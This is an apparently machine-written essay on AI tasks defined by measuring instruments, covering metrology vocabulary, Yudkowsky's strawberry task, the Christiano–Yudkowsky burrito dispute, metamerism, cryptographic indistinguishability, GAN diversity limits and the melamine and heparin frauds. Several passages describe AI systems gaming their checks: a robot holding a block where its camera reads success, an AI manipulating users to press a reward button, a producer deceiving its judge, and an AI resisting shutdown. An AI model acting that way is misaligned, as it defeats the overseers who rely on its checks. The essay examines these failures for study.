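# AI tasks defined by measuring instruments, and what metrology teaches about them

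## Tasks defined by a measuring instrument

An instrument-relative specification defines a task through a test, counting the work as correct when its reading on a named instrument matches that of a reference item within a stated tolerance. An "instrument" here is any procedure that turns an object or an output into a reading, such as a microscope, a software test suite, or a language model that scores essays. People constantly set tasks for AI systems this way, mostly without using the term. Metrologists, who study measurement, have worked out in detail what such a test can establish, but they did so for factories and laboratories, and a capable AI system may be a very different kind of producer.

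Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has a favourite task that at first seems to need no instrument. In a conversation published as MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018), he worded it as "Make two strawberries identical down to the cellular (but not molecular) level." He said this task already contains almost all of the difficulty of alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend). He chose it because it forces the AI to invent new biotechnology, is clearly physically possible, and raises no deep moral question. He worries that the AI might build more superintelligences to help, prevent its own shutdown, or put giant fortresses around the strawberries, all to push the probability of success a little closer to 1.

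In *A central AI alignment problem*, his colleague Nate Soares explains the purpose of each part of the task. The AI must put the two strawberries on a plate and then do nothing else. Copying at the cellular level demands capability. Getting strawberries rather than something else shows that the makers can direct the system. Doing nothing else shows that the system is corrigible, meaning roughly that it leaves its operators in control.

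One complaint about the task is that "identical at the cellular level" is not a scientific concept. That seems right, since biologists have no standard relation of cellular identity between two fruits. The phrase doesn't specify whether the fruits must have the same number of cells, whether each cell must sit in the same place and to what precision, or whether a cell with more sugar in it counts as different. These details hardly affect the thought experiment, because any strict reading will call for new biotechnology, but they matter a good deal to whoever has to inspect the plate and decide whether the AI has done the job.

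Naming an instrument repairs the task's wording. Suppose the task-setter writes, with figures invented here for illustration, "Cut both strawberries into slices ten micrometres thick, stain them with a given dye, and photograph 500 fields of view at matching positions under a light microscope. The job is done if every cell in one fruit has a counterpart of the same type within five micrometres in the other." Two laboratories could follow that instruction and expect to agree. The instruction also includes most of what metrologists ask for. Eight international organisations maintain the field's common vocabulary through the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). The JCGM's *VIM3 2.1 measurement* states that measurement presupposes a description of the quantity suited to the intended use, a procedure, and a calibrated system working under stated conditions.

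The repaired task differs slightly from the original. Slicing destroys the strawberries, so the test needs either a spare pair to slice or an instrument that leaves the fruit intact. The microscope also can't be used to check the "do nothing else" clause. That would need a separate instrument, and it is not clear what the clause should rule out, since the AI has to take atoms and energy from somewhere. In Yudkowsky's wording, the AI makes both strawberries, so it chooses the reference item as well as the copy. It could engineer two very plain strawberries, with few cells in a regular arrangement, which would match more easily than two ordinary ones. A task-setter who wants a particular strawberry copied has to supply it first.

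### The general form

Write *M* for the instrument, *r* for the reference item, *w* for the result that the producer delivers, *d* for a distance between readings and *t* for the tolerance. The rule is to accept *w* when

*d*(*M*(*w*), *M*(*r*)) ≤ *t*.

In the strawberry example, *M* turns a fruit into a map of its cells, *d* counts the cells without a counterpart, and *t* is zero. Because *d* measures the distance between two readings, the objects affect the result only through *M*.

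Unit tests, the small automatic checks programmers write for their code, fit the definition directly. For a sorting routine, *M* runs the routine on 200 fixed lists and records the outputs. The reference item is a routine the programmer trusts or, more often, a file of expected outputs, which is *M*(*r*) written down in advance. The distance is the number of lists on which the outputs differ, and *t* is again zero. Tests of numerical code usually also allow a small rounding difference.

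In a blinded expert comparison, experts see an original *r* and a copy *w* side by side, without labels, and have to pick the original. Let *M*(*x*) be the share of trials in which they pick *x*. If they pick the original in 55 trials out of 100, then *M*(*r*) is 0.55, *M*(*w*) is 0.45 and the distance is 0.10. Random guessing would produce at least 55 correct picks nearly one time in five, so a tolerance of zero would make little sense here. The reading depends on both objects, since experts might pick the same copy much less often beside a different original.

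The Turing test has the same structure, with a person as the reference item. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and judges which is which, and *M*(*x*) is the share of interrogators who take *x* for the human. Alan Turing forecast in 1950 that within about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. Later readers have often treated this forecast as a pass mark, which allows readings of 0.7 for the human and 0.3 for the machine, so *t* is a fairly lenient 0.4.

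A strict metrologist could refuse to call some of this measurement, because the third edition of the vocabulary excludes nominal properties, such as blood group or "written by a human", which have no size or order. The draft fourth edition, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), adds a chapter on examining nominal properties, with its own entries for calibration, uncertainty and traceability. The draft went out for a vote between April and July 2026.

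Luca Mari, a metrologist who works on the field's vocabulary, offers a more useful test of whether a panel or an AI judge counts as an instrument. *Fundamental concepts of metrology* (Mari, 2025) distinguishes a measurement result from an opinion by whether it comes with a public and transparent statement of its reliability, not by its truth or quality. Reliability depends on how firmly the result connects to the thing measured and on whether different people understand the result in the same way. By this test, a panel of experts or a language model can serve as an instrument, but only after somebody has found out and published how often it errs.

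### The vocabulary in one example

The standard worked example of an accept-or-reject test comes from *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) to judging conformity by measurement. In the example, a supplier makes wire-wound resistors with a nominal resistance of 1,500 ohms and checks each one with a fast ohmmeter.

The resistance of the individual resistor is the *measurand*, which JCGM's *VIM3 2.3 measurand* defines as the "quantity intended to be measured". The second edition had said "particular quantity subject to measurement". The change was deliberate, and *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology* points out that it obliges the analyst to think clearly about what to measure and to state it. Even in ordinary measurements, the quantity measured can differ from the one intended. Someone who wants the length of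 a steel rod at 20 °C but measures it at 23 °C has measured a different length and has to correct for the difference.

The number on the ohmmeter's display is the *reading*. People infer resistance from the reading rather than observing it directly, and *calibration* justifies that inference. JCGM describes calibration as a two-step operation in which a technician first applies the meter to standards of known resistance and records each reading, then uses that record to convert later readings into results.

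Readings from a calibrated meter still scatter, and the calibration itself is slightly off. *Measurement uncertainty* expresses how widely the values that one could attribute to the measurand spread, given the available information. For the fast ohmmeter, it is 0.04 ohms, stated as a standard deviation. According to JCGM's *VIM3 2.26 measurement uncertainty*, it also includes definitional uncertainty, which arises because the measurand is not fully defined. For a resistor, that part is tiny. Metrologists have not settled the definition of uncertainty. The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) record a proposal to define it as the doubt about the measurand's value that remains after a measurement. Two thirds of some 450 respondents at a webinar liked the idea, and half also wanted more justification. The drafters kept the old wording.

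The supplier requires a resistor's true resistance to lie between 1,499.8 and 1,500.2 ohms, a range called the *tolerance interval*. Because the meter is imperfect, the supplier accepts a resistor only if the reading falls between 1,499.82 and 1,500.18 ohms. These two values are the *acceptance limits*. The 0.02 ohms between each acceptance limit and the nearest end of the tolerance interval is a *guard band*.

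Two kinds of mistake remain possible. In a *false acceptance* the resistor is out of tolerance and passes anyway, and in a *false rejection* it is within tolerance and fails. The supplier's machine turns out resistors with a standard deviation of 0.12 ohms around the nominal value, so about 10 in every 100 are bad before anyone inspects them. OIML calculates what the inspection does to an average hundred:

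| | Within tolerance | Out of tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 83 | 1 (false acceptance) |
| Rejected | 7 (false rejections) | 9 |

Inspection cuts the share of bad resistors among those shipped from about 10 per cent to about 1 per cent, but it also scraps seven good ones, nearly half of everything rejected. For a given machine and meter, moving the acceptance limits to ship fewer bad resistors means scrapping more good ones, and vice versa.

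The resistor test fits the general form. *M* is the ohmmeter, 1,500 stands in for *M*(*r*), the distance is the plain difference, and *t* is 0.18. But 0.18 is an acceptance limit on the reading. The requirement on the resistance itself was 0.2, and the general form has no symbol for that requirement. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which accredits British testing laboratories, uses "specification" to mean a requirement on the "true" value of a quantity, and "decision rule" to mean the agreed way of getting from a measured value to a verdict. By that usage, an instrument-relative specification is a decision rule without a specification.

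If a task requires only passing the test, false acceptance cannot happen, because there is no other fact the verdict could be wrong about. Someone who would feel cheated by a strawberry that matched under the microscope but poisoned whoever ate it had a measurand in mind and did not write it down.

Writing it down is not enough, because someone also has to be able to check it. The supplier knows how the machine's output varies because it measured a sample with a much better ohmmeter, one with negligible uncertainty. Showing that a particular accepted resistor is bad also requires a separate measurement far more accurate than the inspection. A better meter exists for resistors, but the judge that accepted an essay or a research plan may be the best one available.

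### The burrito dispute

In *Goal-concept identification*, Yudkowsky (2016) names and describes the problem of getting the measurand across to a machine. His example is telling an AI to bring a strawberry, and not a plastic one, in such a way that it pursues what the speaker meant. He deliberately keeps the problem small by excluding side effects and philosophical doubts about what a strawberry is. He thinks people have a good enough idea of what one is, as long as nobody is deliberately trying to fool them.

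Showing the AI examples is the obvious approach, but it can go wrong. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, a page on Arbital, the wiki that carried much of Yudkowsky's writing on alignment, explains how. One user holds strawberries and other objects up to a webcam while another, in a control room, presses a button for each strawberry. "Strawberry" and "event that makes the user press the button" fit the training examples equally well. An AI that learned the second would, in the terms of the resistor example, have learned the reading instead of the measurand, and it might study the user and look for other ways to get the button pressed.

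A comment on the page relays a real case from the roboticist Chelsea Finn. Her group demonstrated a task to a robot (putting a block into a slot, as the commenter remembered it), trained the robot to recognise success, and then trained it to bring about whatever it would recognise as success. The robot held the block where it appeared on camera to be in the slot, though it was nowhere near it. Adding the positions of the robot's joints to the readings apparently fixed the problem.

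The same page proposes that an AI should learn narrow concepts. For example, after being shown twenty burritos, it should make a twenty-first very much like them. Then nobody has to think of every poison in advance and add poisoned burritos to the training data as bad examples. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments, which led to a dispute over whether an instrument should define the task at all.

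Christiano (2016) wrote that he felt "hopeless" about having the AI extend the concept "burrito" to new cases as its makers intended. He preferred to define a burrito as whatever a burrito-identifier would accept given enough time, where the identifier is a process that people can actually run. The AI then only has to predict the identifier correctly. He also argued that no one has to engineer narrow concepts by hand to make the AI cautious. If "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, a system trained on the identifier's verdicts can learn it and earn high reward by sticking to definite burritos.

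Yudkowsky disagreed. He thought generalising cautiously from sample burritos was much simpler than stating an ideal criterion for burritos, which would have to cover every poison that people could detect given enough computing power. He also asked whether Christiano was imagining a machine that nobody could short-circuit by seizing the reward channel and that would catch even poisons unknown to its builders. Another comment in the Arbital thread raises the worry that any system that maximises a classifier's score might model how humans recognise burritos and then produce some weird object whose appearance makes them suddenly certain it is a burrito.

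Christiano replied that the difficulty depends on how strong the judge has to be. If it must be extremely powerful, he agreed that building it looks tough. If it need only be modestly stronger than the producer, he thought the problem looks "much less scary", because the judge can work on a random 1 per cent of cases and spend fifty times the producer's resources on each. Averaged over all the burritos, judging then uses half as many resources as producing. He thought the second case was more likely but said he was not sure.

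Christiano proposed that the judge assess the steps of the plan before the producer takes them, examine the producer's computation, and change the training to make that computation easier to understand, rather than only inspect the finished burrito. The judge needs all this because even a judge that is smarter overall can miss a thought that the producer happens on, so the producer may expect to deceive it. He said the biggest open problem for his approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge win.

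For his side to be right, someone has to be able to build such a judge, a modest advantage has to be enough, and the channel that carries its verdicts has to be secure. With random checking, the producer also has to treat unjudged burritos the same as judged ones, because ninety-nine in a hundred go out unjudged. Under the words "given enough time", the standard is the verdict that the identifier would eventually reach, but any real check stops early. So Christiano does have a measurand distinct from the reading, and false acceptance is possible again.

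On Yudkowsky's side of the argument, the AI's sense of similarity must agree with the human one wherever a difference could kill. Botulinum toxin, the example in the thread, is deadly in amounts too small to see or to weigh on a kitchen scale. A boundary around twenty safe burritos has to exclude a burrito with a trace of the toxin but include one that is slightly longer than the rest. The AI also has to aim at that concept and not at the button. Its makers would have to check whether it does by testing it or looking inside it, and both methods would rely on an instrument.

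## What "indistinguishable" leaves undetermined

Any instrument sorts the things it can measure into classes with equal readings. Every resistor that makes the ohmmeter show 1,500.03 belongs to one class, whatever its colour or age. With a tolerance of zero, an instrument-relative specification accepts exactly the items in the reference item's class and does not rank them. If sorting routines are tested only on the 200 fixed lists, a well-written routine falls in the same class as a table that holds the 200 expected outputs and returns nonsense for any other list.

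The instrument determines how large the class is and what it contains. In simple cases one can calculate both.

### Two readings of three unknowns

Suppose a powder contains three substances in amounts *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, in grams. One detector responds to the first two and another to the last two:

*a* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *b* = *x*₂ + *x*₃.

Reference powders with amounts (3, 2, 3) and (4, 1, 4) both give *a* = 5 and *b* = 5. They differ by (1, −1, 1). The extra gram of the first substance cancels the missing gram of the second in *a*, and the extra gram of the third cancels it in *b*. Multiples of (1, −1, 1) are the only changes that leave both *a* and *b* the same, and together they form the *null space* of the measurement.

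The whole class is therefore (3 + *s*, 2 − *s*, 3 + *s*). Amounts can't be negative, so *s* runs from −3 to 2. At *s* = −3 the mixture is (0, 5, 0), which is pure second substance, and at *s* = 2 it is (5, 0, 5), which has none of it. If the second substance is a drug and the others are fillers, a powder with no drug in it meets the specification, and people who adulterate goods look for such gaps.

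More precise detectors would not help, because the two pairs of readings are exactly equal. More decimal places, or the average of a thousand repeats, would only confirm the match. A small uncertainty on *a* means that the sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ is known precisely, but it does not help determine how the sum divides between *x*₁ and *x*₂.

A third reading that measures *x*₁ alone separates the powders, since it gives 3 for one and 4 for the other. It also fixes *s*, and with it all three amounts. A detector for *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + *x*₃ doesn't separate them, because it only measures *a* + *b* again and gives 10 both times. A reading *c*₁*x*₁ + *c*₂*x*₂ + *c*₃*x*₃ separates the powders exactly when *c*₁ − *c*₂ + *c*₃ is not zero. So even a crude second instrument is useful if it responds to changes that the first one misses. A kitchen scale would work here, since the powders weigh 8 and 9 grams.

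Medical scanners have the same problem on a larger scale, because they often take too few readings to fix every point of the picture. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (2020) splits the imaged object into a part that the data fix stably and a null part that has to come from prior assumptions. The first part is (5/3, 10/3, 5/3) for both powders. The null part is 4/3 of (1, −1, 1) for the reference and 7/3 of (1, −1, 1) for the other. A program trained on many powders might guess the 4/3 correctly, but the guess would come from those earlier powders. More training can improve such guesses, but it adds no readings. With real scanners, the null part also includes changes that the scanner registers too weakly to recover from the noise. According to *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026), one can use assumptions about the null space to derive both the smallest possible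 error and the hallucinations of AI reconstruction (realistic details that the data do not support).

### Colours that match under one lamp

The human eye has a very large null space. The spectrum of a light is its power at each wavelength, and colour vision reduces it to the responses of three kinds of cone cell. da Fonseca and Samengo (2020), in *Statistical properties of color matching functions*, describe this as a projection from an infinite-dimensional space onto three dimensions. If an engineer samples the spectrum every 10 nanometres from 400 to 700, it becomes a list *f* of 31 numbers. Put the cones' sensitivities in a matrix *S* with 31 rows and three columns. Then, in the notation of the survey *Digital Color Imaging*, two lights *f* and *g* match in colour when

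*S*ᵀ*f* = *S*ᵀ*g*.

Three readings of a spectrum described by 31 numbers leave a null space of 28 dimensions. Different spectra that look the same are *metamers*, and *Ambiguity, Invisibility, and Negativity* (2023) calls the differences between them "invisible metamers".

Differences that an instrument can't detect are often harmless, and whole industries depend on this. A screen shows a lemon by mixing red and green light, without reproducing the lemon's spectrum, and viewers don't mind because they can only check the colour with the same three kinds of cone that the screen was designed for. Problems arise when the user's instrument differs from the inspector's. People with a variant cone pigment have a different null space (the set of spectral differences their eyes can't detect), so they may see a difference where others see a match. To set a common reference, the International Commission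 on Illumination (CIE) in 1931 turned the matches made by a group of test subjects into a fixed table, the standard observer. Laboratories can now calculate whether two colours match by this standard without testing people each time.

For paint or cloth, the lamp is part of the instrument, because the light that reaches the eye is the lamp's power at each wavelength times the fraction that the surface reflects. If *L* is a diagonal matrix containing the lamp's spectrum, two surfaces with reflectances *r*₁ and *r*₂ match when *S*ᵀ*L*(*r*₁ − *r*₂) = 0. A different lamp changes *L* and therefore the null space, so two fabrics can match in the shop but not at home. In the powder example, the equivalent change would be for the first detector to respond twice as strongly to *x*₁. It would then read 8 for one powder and 9 for the other.

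*One-to-Many Spectral Upsampling of Reflectances and Transmittances* (2023) does this on purpose in computer graphics. One palette has 32 reflectances that all give the same neutral colour under D65, a standard form of daylight, but various colours under F2, a standard fluorescent lamp. The same method can hide a pattern or a photograph of a cat in a surface under one light and reveal it under the other.

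Colour scientists grade such matches with an index of metamerism. They take two samples that match under a reference lamp, usually D65, and calculate the colours of both under a test lamp. The index is the distance between those colours, on a scale where one or two units is roughly the smallest difference that people notice. To find the worst case, they calculate a *metamer mismatch volume*, the set of all colours that a surface could have under the test lamp, given its colour under the reference lamp. *Spherical sampling methods for the calculation of metamer mismatch volumes* (2019) treats a change of sensor, such as a camera in place of an eye, as mathematically equivalent to a change of lamp.

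A metamerism index of zero shows only that two samples match under the lamps tested. Two lamps give six readings of a reflectance described by 31 numbers, so the reflectance can still vary in at least 25 dimensions without changing the readings. Only a spectral match, in which the two reflectances are equal at every wavelength, guarantees a match under every lamp.

In practice, what the counterfeiter can make also limits what can go wrong. *What Color is the Sky (for a non-human)?* (2026) works out when a mixture of white light and a single pure wavelength can match a given light, for an animal with *N* kinds of receptor. Many wavelengths work if the animal has two kinds, but there is often no such mixture if it has more than three. The null space is still enormous, but a producer who can only mix two lights may be unable to reach it. That assumption is much less safe for a producer with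 a large and unknown repertoire.

### Copies of copies

The matches so far were exact. With a tolerance above zero, matching no longer sorts objects into separate classes, because being indistinguishable within a resolution is not *transitive*. Suppose a comparator can't detect differences below 1 millimetre, and three rods measure 10.0, 10.6 and 11.2 millimetres. The first rod passes as a copy of the second, and the second as a copy of the third, but the comparator can detect the 1.2 millimetre difference between the first and third.

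The psychologist Duncan Luce built a theory of preference on this point in 1956. He imagined 401 cups of coffee, the first with one cube of sugar and the last with five, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, yet most people clearly prefer either the first cup or the last.

Rounding restores transitivity. A display in whole millimetres reads 10, 11 and 11 for the three rods, and equal readings again form equivalence classes. But it separates rods of 10.4 and 10.6 millimetres while treating rods of 10.6 and 11.4 millimetres as equal, even though the first pair is closer in length.

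Suppose a workshop makes each rod by copying the previous one, and each copy is 0.6 millimetres out. Every copy passes. If the errors go either way at random, the tenth copy will typically be about 1.9 millimetres off the original. If they all go the same way, as they may well do when shorter rods save material, it will be 6 millimetres off. A software team that compares each release only with the last one runs the same risk, and so does anyone who trains a language model to imitate a model that was itself trained to imitate another.

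Comparing every copy with the original solves this by keeping each copy within 1 millimetre of it, though two copies can still differ from each other by nearly 2 millimetres. This requires keeping the original, which is impossible if the test destroys it, as slicing does. Calibration also relies on a chain of comparisons, from a national standard down to a workshop gauge. Metrologists require the chain to be documented and account for the uncertainty each link adds.

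### Guarantees against every efficient test

Cryptographers use "indistinguishable" in a much stronger sense. They consider two random sources, one producing *x* and the other *y*, and a test *A* that outputs 1 or 0. The *advantage* of the test is

|Pr[*A*(*x*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*y*) = 1]|.

The sources are *computationally indistinguishable* if this advantage is negligible for every efficient test. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter, such as the length of a key. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over every such power.

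A pseudorandom generator shows how different two indistinguishable sources can be. A generator that turns a seed of 128 random bits into a million bits can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so it misses almost all of them. Anyone with unlimited time could recognise its outputs by running it on every seed. But if the generator is good, no feasible test distinguishes its outputs from truly random strings noticeably better than guessing would.

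To pass one named test, a producer only has to land in the right class for that test, and can study the test beforehand. A guarantee against all efficient tests also covers tests nobody has thought of yet, and it extends to use. If a weather simulation gave noticeably different forecasts with the generator's bits than with truly random ones, the simulation would itself be an efficient test that separates the two sources, which the guarantee rules out. Passing a named test gives no such assurance. A strawberry that matches under the microscope may still be poisonous, unless the guarantee also covers feeding it to a mouse and waiting a day.

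Indistinguishability also survives repeated copying better here than it does with the rods. Any test's advantage in telling the first source in a chain from the last is at most the sum of its advantages at each step. The same rule applies to the rods, but their steps of 0.6 soon add up, whereas the sum of a moderate number of negligible advantages is still negligible.

Nobody can run every efficient test, so cryptographers instead prove that any test that separated the sources would also solve a problem they believe to be hard. The guarantee depends on that belief. If P equalled NP, meaning roughly that a computer could quickly find any solution it can quickly check, almost all cryptography would be breakable in theory. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, reported that the question was still open in late November 2026 and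 that most computer scientists expected P not to equal NP. AI had not publicly broken any widely used modern encryption by then. In October OpenAI had released proofs for hundreds of open problems, but Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, judged that none of them brought P versus NP closer to being settled. Even a proof that P differs from NP would not establish the guarantee, because cryptography needs problems that are hard in typical cases as well as in the worst one.

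Beliefs about hardness can also change quickly. Parekh (2026), in *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the US National Security Agency urged an immediate move to stronger encryption after AI companies privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses. Government agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat.

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to AI predictions, such as whether a patient will survive five years. A predictor passes if no test in a chosen class can distinguish real outcomes from outcomes drawn with the predicted probabilities. Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient test can identify which are which. A predictor that gives everyone a probability of one half then passes, although its probability is wrong for every patient.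 In this case no one with limited computing power could do better, but passing still leaves undetermined which patients will survive.

How complex a predictor must be to pass also depends on what the tester can see. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, a medical board might see only the outcomes, see the predictions as well, query the program about patients of its choice, or read the code. With either of the first two kinds of access, some predictor of size roughly proportional to that of the tests can pass. For querying and reading code, they proved under plausible assumptions that the complexity required can grow faster than any polynomial. *Defensive Generation* (2026) extends the approach from yes-or-no outcomes to richer ones, with an efficient method that avoids going through the tests one by one.

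In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) proved that ordinary training can give language models a guarantee of this kind. Their proof covers recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If training minimises the error in predicting the next token, no recurrent network up to a chosen size can distinguish *k* consecutive tokens of the model's text from real text with more than a small advantage. Any network that could do so could be used to reweight the model's outputs and lower the prediction error, so no such network exists once the error can hardly fall any further.

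This result is far stronger than a good benchmark score because nobody has to know the tests in advance. It assumes that training finds the minimum loss for a given model size, which practical methods may not do. The model is also compared with the training text, including its mistakes.

An experiment can include only some of the tests that a definition of "indistinguishable" covers. In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, Hasan (2026) trained small "student" models to imitate larger "teachers". Hasan defined success relative to stated prompts, a number of queries, a computing budget and a class of adversaries that try to tell student from teacher. For one pair of models, training raised the similarity in meaning between their answers from 0.788 to 0.862. An AI judge's accuracy at picking out the teacher's answer fell from 15.8 to 8.1 percentage points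 above the 50 per cent expected by chance. The definition is based on the best adversary in the class, but an experiment can include only adversaries that somebody has built, so the true advantage may be larger than the measured one.

### Observers of limited size

A result about image generators shows how little a producer may need to pass a whole class of tests. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one neural network, the generator, makes images, and a second, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. The two train against each other until the discriminator does no better than guessing. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that, even then, the generator may have learned only a small part of the variety in the real images.

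The argument is easiest to follow with a finite number of tests, each of which gives an image a score between 0 and 1. Suppose a generator only repeats a list of *m* real images drawn at random. By a standard bound, the chance that one test's average score on this list differs by more than *ε* from its average on all real images is at most 2exp(−2*m**ε*²). With *N* tests, the chance that any of them differs by more than *ε* is at most *N* times as large. Once that product falls below 1, there must be a list for which all *N* averages are within *ε*. For *ε* = 0.1, 381 images are enough for 1,000 tests, and 726 for a million. The required length grows with the logarithm of the number of tests, which the textbook treatment in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies as the crucial feature.

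Similar settings of a discriminator's *p* adjustable parameters give similar scores, so a finite grid of settings can stand in for all possible ones. The logarithm of the grid's size is roughly proportional to *p*. A list of about *p*/*ε*² images, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, is therefore enough that no discriminator of that size can distinguish it from the full distribution of real images by a margin of more than about *ε*. For a million parameters and *ε* = 0.1, that is on the order of a hundred million images, very few compared with all possible faces. Training the discriminator on more real images does not help, because its capacity is the limit.

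Every image on the list is a genuine photograph, so nobody could find the fault by examining images one at a time. Arora and colleagues add that if the human visual cortex resembles a network of moderate size, images could look realistic to people even if the generator has not learned the real distribution.

The theorem shows only that such generators exist. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, looked for them with a test based on the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. Similarly, if a generator can produce only *N* images, a sample of about √*N* is likely to contain a duplicate. They generated batches of celebrity faces, had a computer pick the 20 most similar pairs, and inspected those by eye. For two of the GANs, a batch of about 400 contained a near-duplicate at least half the time, which suggests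 fewer than about 160,000 distinct faces. For a third GAN, it took batches of 1,000, which suggests about a million. The duplicates were not copies of training photographs.

In a rough further experiment, diversity grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator and then levelled off, much as the theory suggests. These are old systems and small experiments, but the lesson about instruments does not depend on them. A test of a whole batch can reveal a lack of diversity that a test of single images cannot.

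*Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (2018) argues, more hopefully, that discriminators designed for a specific family of generators can, in principle, detect the missing variety. Designing such a discriminator requires knowing what kind of generator it will test.

Without such knowledge, a much bigger discriminator may not help either. In *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) built very simple generators whose outputs are far from the target distribution, yet no polynomial-size discriminator whose scores don't change too abruptly can detect the difference. Their proof assumes that there is a pseudorandom generator in which each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed. They also showed why such guarantees need assumptions. Proving unconditionally that a generator gets past even a fairly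 restricted class of discriminators would bring breakthroughs in proving what small circuits cannot compute.

This bears on Christiano's hope that a judge need only be modestly stronger than the producer. Under that assumption, a discriminator far larger than the generator still fails if it sees only finished outputs. Christiano's judge would also examine the producer's computation, where it might learn things it could not feasibly learn from the outputs, such as that a short random seed determines a much longer output.

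## Substitutes that pass an honest test

An item can pass a sound test, run as its designers intended, and still be wrong, because it gives the same reading as a good item. Nobody has to tamper with the instrument, and the item doesn't have to behave differently under test, the way some diesel cars did by running clean only during emissions checks. Sometimes a fraudster looks for such an item, and sometimes a producer makes one by accident without knowing it is wrong.

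### Melamine in milk

A dairy wants to know how much protein is in the raw milk it buys, since sellers can dilute milk with water. Laboratories usually estimate protein from nitrogen. In the Kjeldahl method, a chemist heats the sample in acid to convert its nitrogen into ammonium, measures the ammonium, and multiplies the nitrogen content by a fixed factor (6.38 for milk) to estimate protein. *Voltamperometric Discrimination of Urea and Melamine Adulterated Skimmed Milk Powder* points out that the method can't distinguish protein nitrogen from other nitrogen. Unadulterated milk contains some non-protein nitrogen, mostly as urea, but the amount is small and fairly steady, so the estimate works well as long as nobody adds other nitrogen compounds to raise the result.

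Melamine is a cheap industrial chemical used in laminates, glues and kitchenware. It is 66.6 per cent nitrogen by mass, according to *Occurrence of Melamine and Cyanuric Acid in Breast Milk*, so a test that estimates protein from nitrogen counts one gram of melamine as about 4.2 grams of protein. If a seller adds a quarter of a litre of water to a litre of milk containing 32 grams of protein, the protein falls to 25.6 grams per litre. Adding about 1.5 grams of melamine per litre brings the reading back up to 32.

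People at milk-collecting stations in China did this on a large scale. Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues (2009) reconstructed the events for the World Health Organization (WHO) in *The Melamine Incident*. By December 2007, customers were complaining to manufacturers about sick babies with discoloured urine, and the first child died on 1 May 2008. The Sanlu Group, whose infant formula was the worst affected, detected melamine in its products in June and told the local government in August. The provincial government learned of it on 9 September, the day a Shanghai newspaper reported 14 infants with kidney stones. Investigators then found melamine in the formula of 22 manufacturers.

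By 1 December 2008 the Chinese Ministry of Health had confirmed 294,000 cases and six deaths. Gossner and colleagues think the true number of cases was higher, because many children with stones had no symptoms. They estimate that infants fed the most affected brand took in about 40 to 120 times the daily amount that WHO's experts later judged tolerable.

Specialists already knew about the gap in the nitrogen test. Melamine had caused kidney failure in pets in South Korea in 2004 and in the United States in 2007, and in the 2007 case someone had added it to a pet food ingredient. Yet the protein test for milk did not change until children fell ill.

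Regulators then added a separate test for melamine. China set provisional limits of 1 milligram per kilogram in infant formula and 2.5 in other foods. *Occurrence of 5-Hydroxymethylfurfural, Acrylamide, 3-Monochloro-1,2-Propanoldiol and Melamine in Infant Formulas* reports that Europe, the United States and Canada adopted these limits. Some countries insisted on zero. But traces of melamine get into food from packaging and pesticides, and a Canadian survey found them in 60 of 80 local formulas. Gossner and colleagues note that a zero limit in practice allows any amount the laboratory's method fails to detect.

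A limit of 1 milligram of melamine per kilogram of formula also makes the fraud pointless, since that much adds only about 4 milligrams of apparent protein. But the limit covers only melamine, and fraudsters have also used urea, which a melamine test doesn't detect. A more general fix is to precipitate the protein first and measure only the nitrogen in the precipitate. Melamine and urea stay in the liquid, so a fraudster would need something cheap and rich in nitrogen that precipitates with the protein.

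### Contaminated heparin

The standard test for heparin measured what the drug is for, whereas the melamine disaster could be blamed on a test that measured something too remote from what people wanted.

Heparin prevents blood clots, and manufacturers extract it mainly from pig intestines. It is a mixture of many similar sugar chains, which vary between species and even between individual animals, and chemists cannot fully sequence them. Regulators therefore controlled the drug mainly by its effect. *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* (Devlin, Mycroft-West and colleagues, 2019) explains that laboratories checked whether a sample prevented clotting as well as a known control did. This is in effect an instrument-relative specification, with the control as the reference item. It relied on the assumption that a contaminated sample would be weaker and so fail.

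Oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS) breaks that assumption because it also prevents clotting. Chemists can make it from chondroitin sulfate, an inexpensive substance that people take for arthritis, so a producer who replaces some of the heparin with OSCS saves money and keeps the potency. Unlike heparin, OSCS activates a protein in blood plasma called prekallikrein, which leads to the release of bradykinin, as *The effect of increasing the sulfation level of chondroitin sulfate* describes. Bradykinin widens the blood vessels and can make the patient's blood pressure drop sharply, but a clotting test doesn't detect any of these effects.

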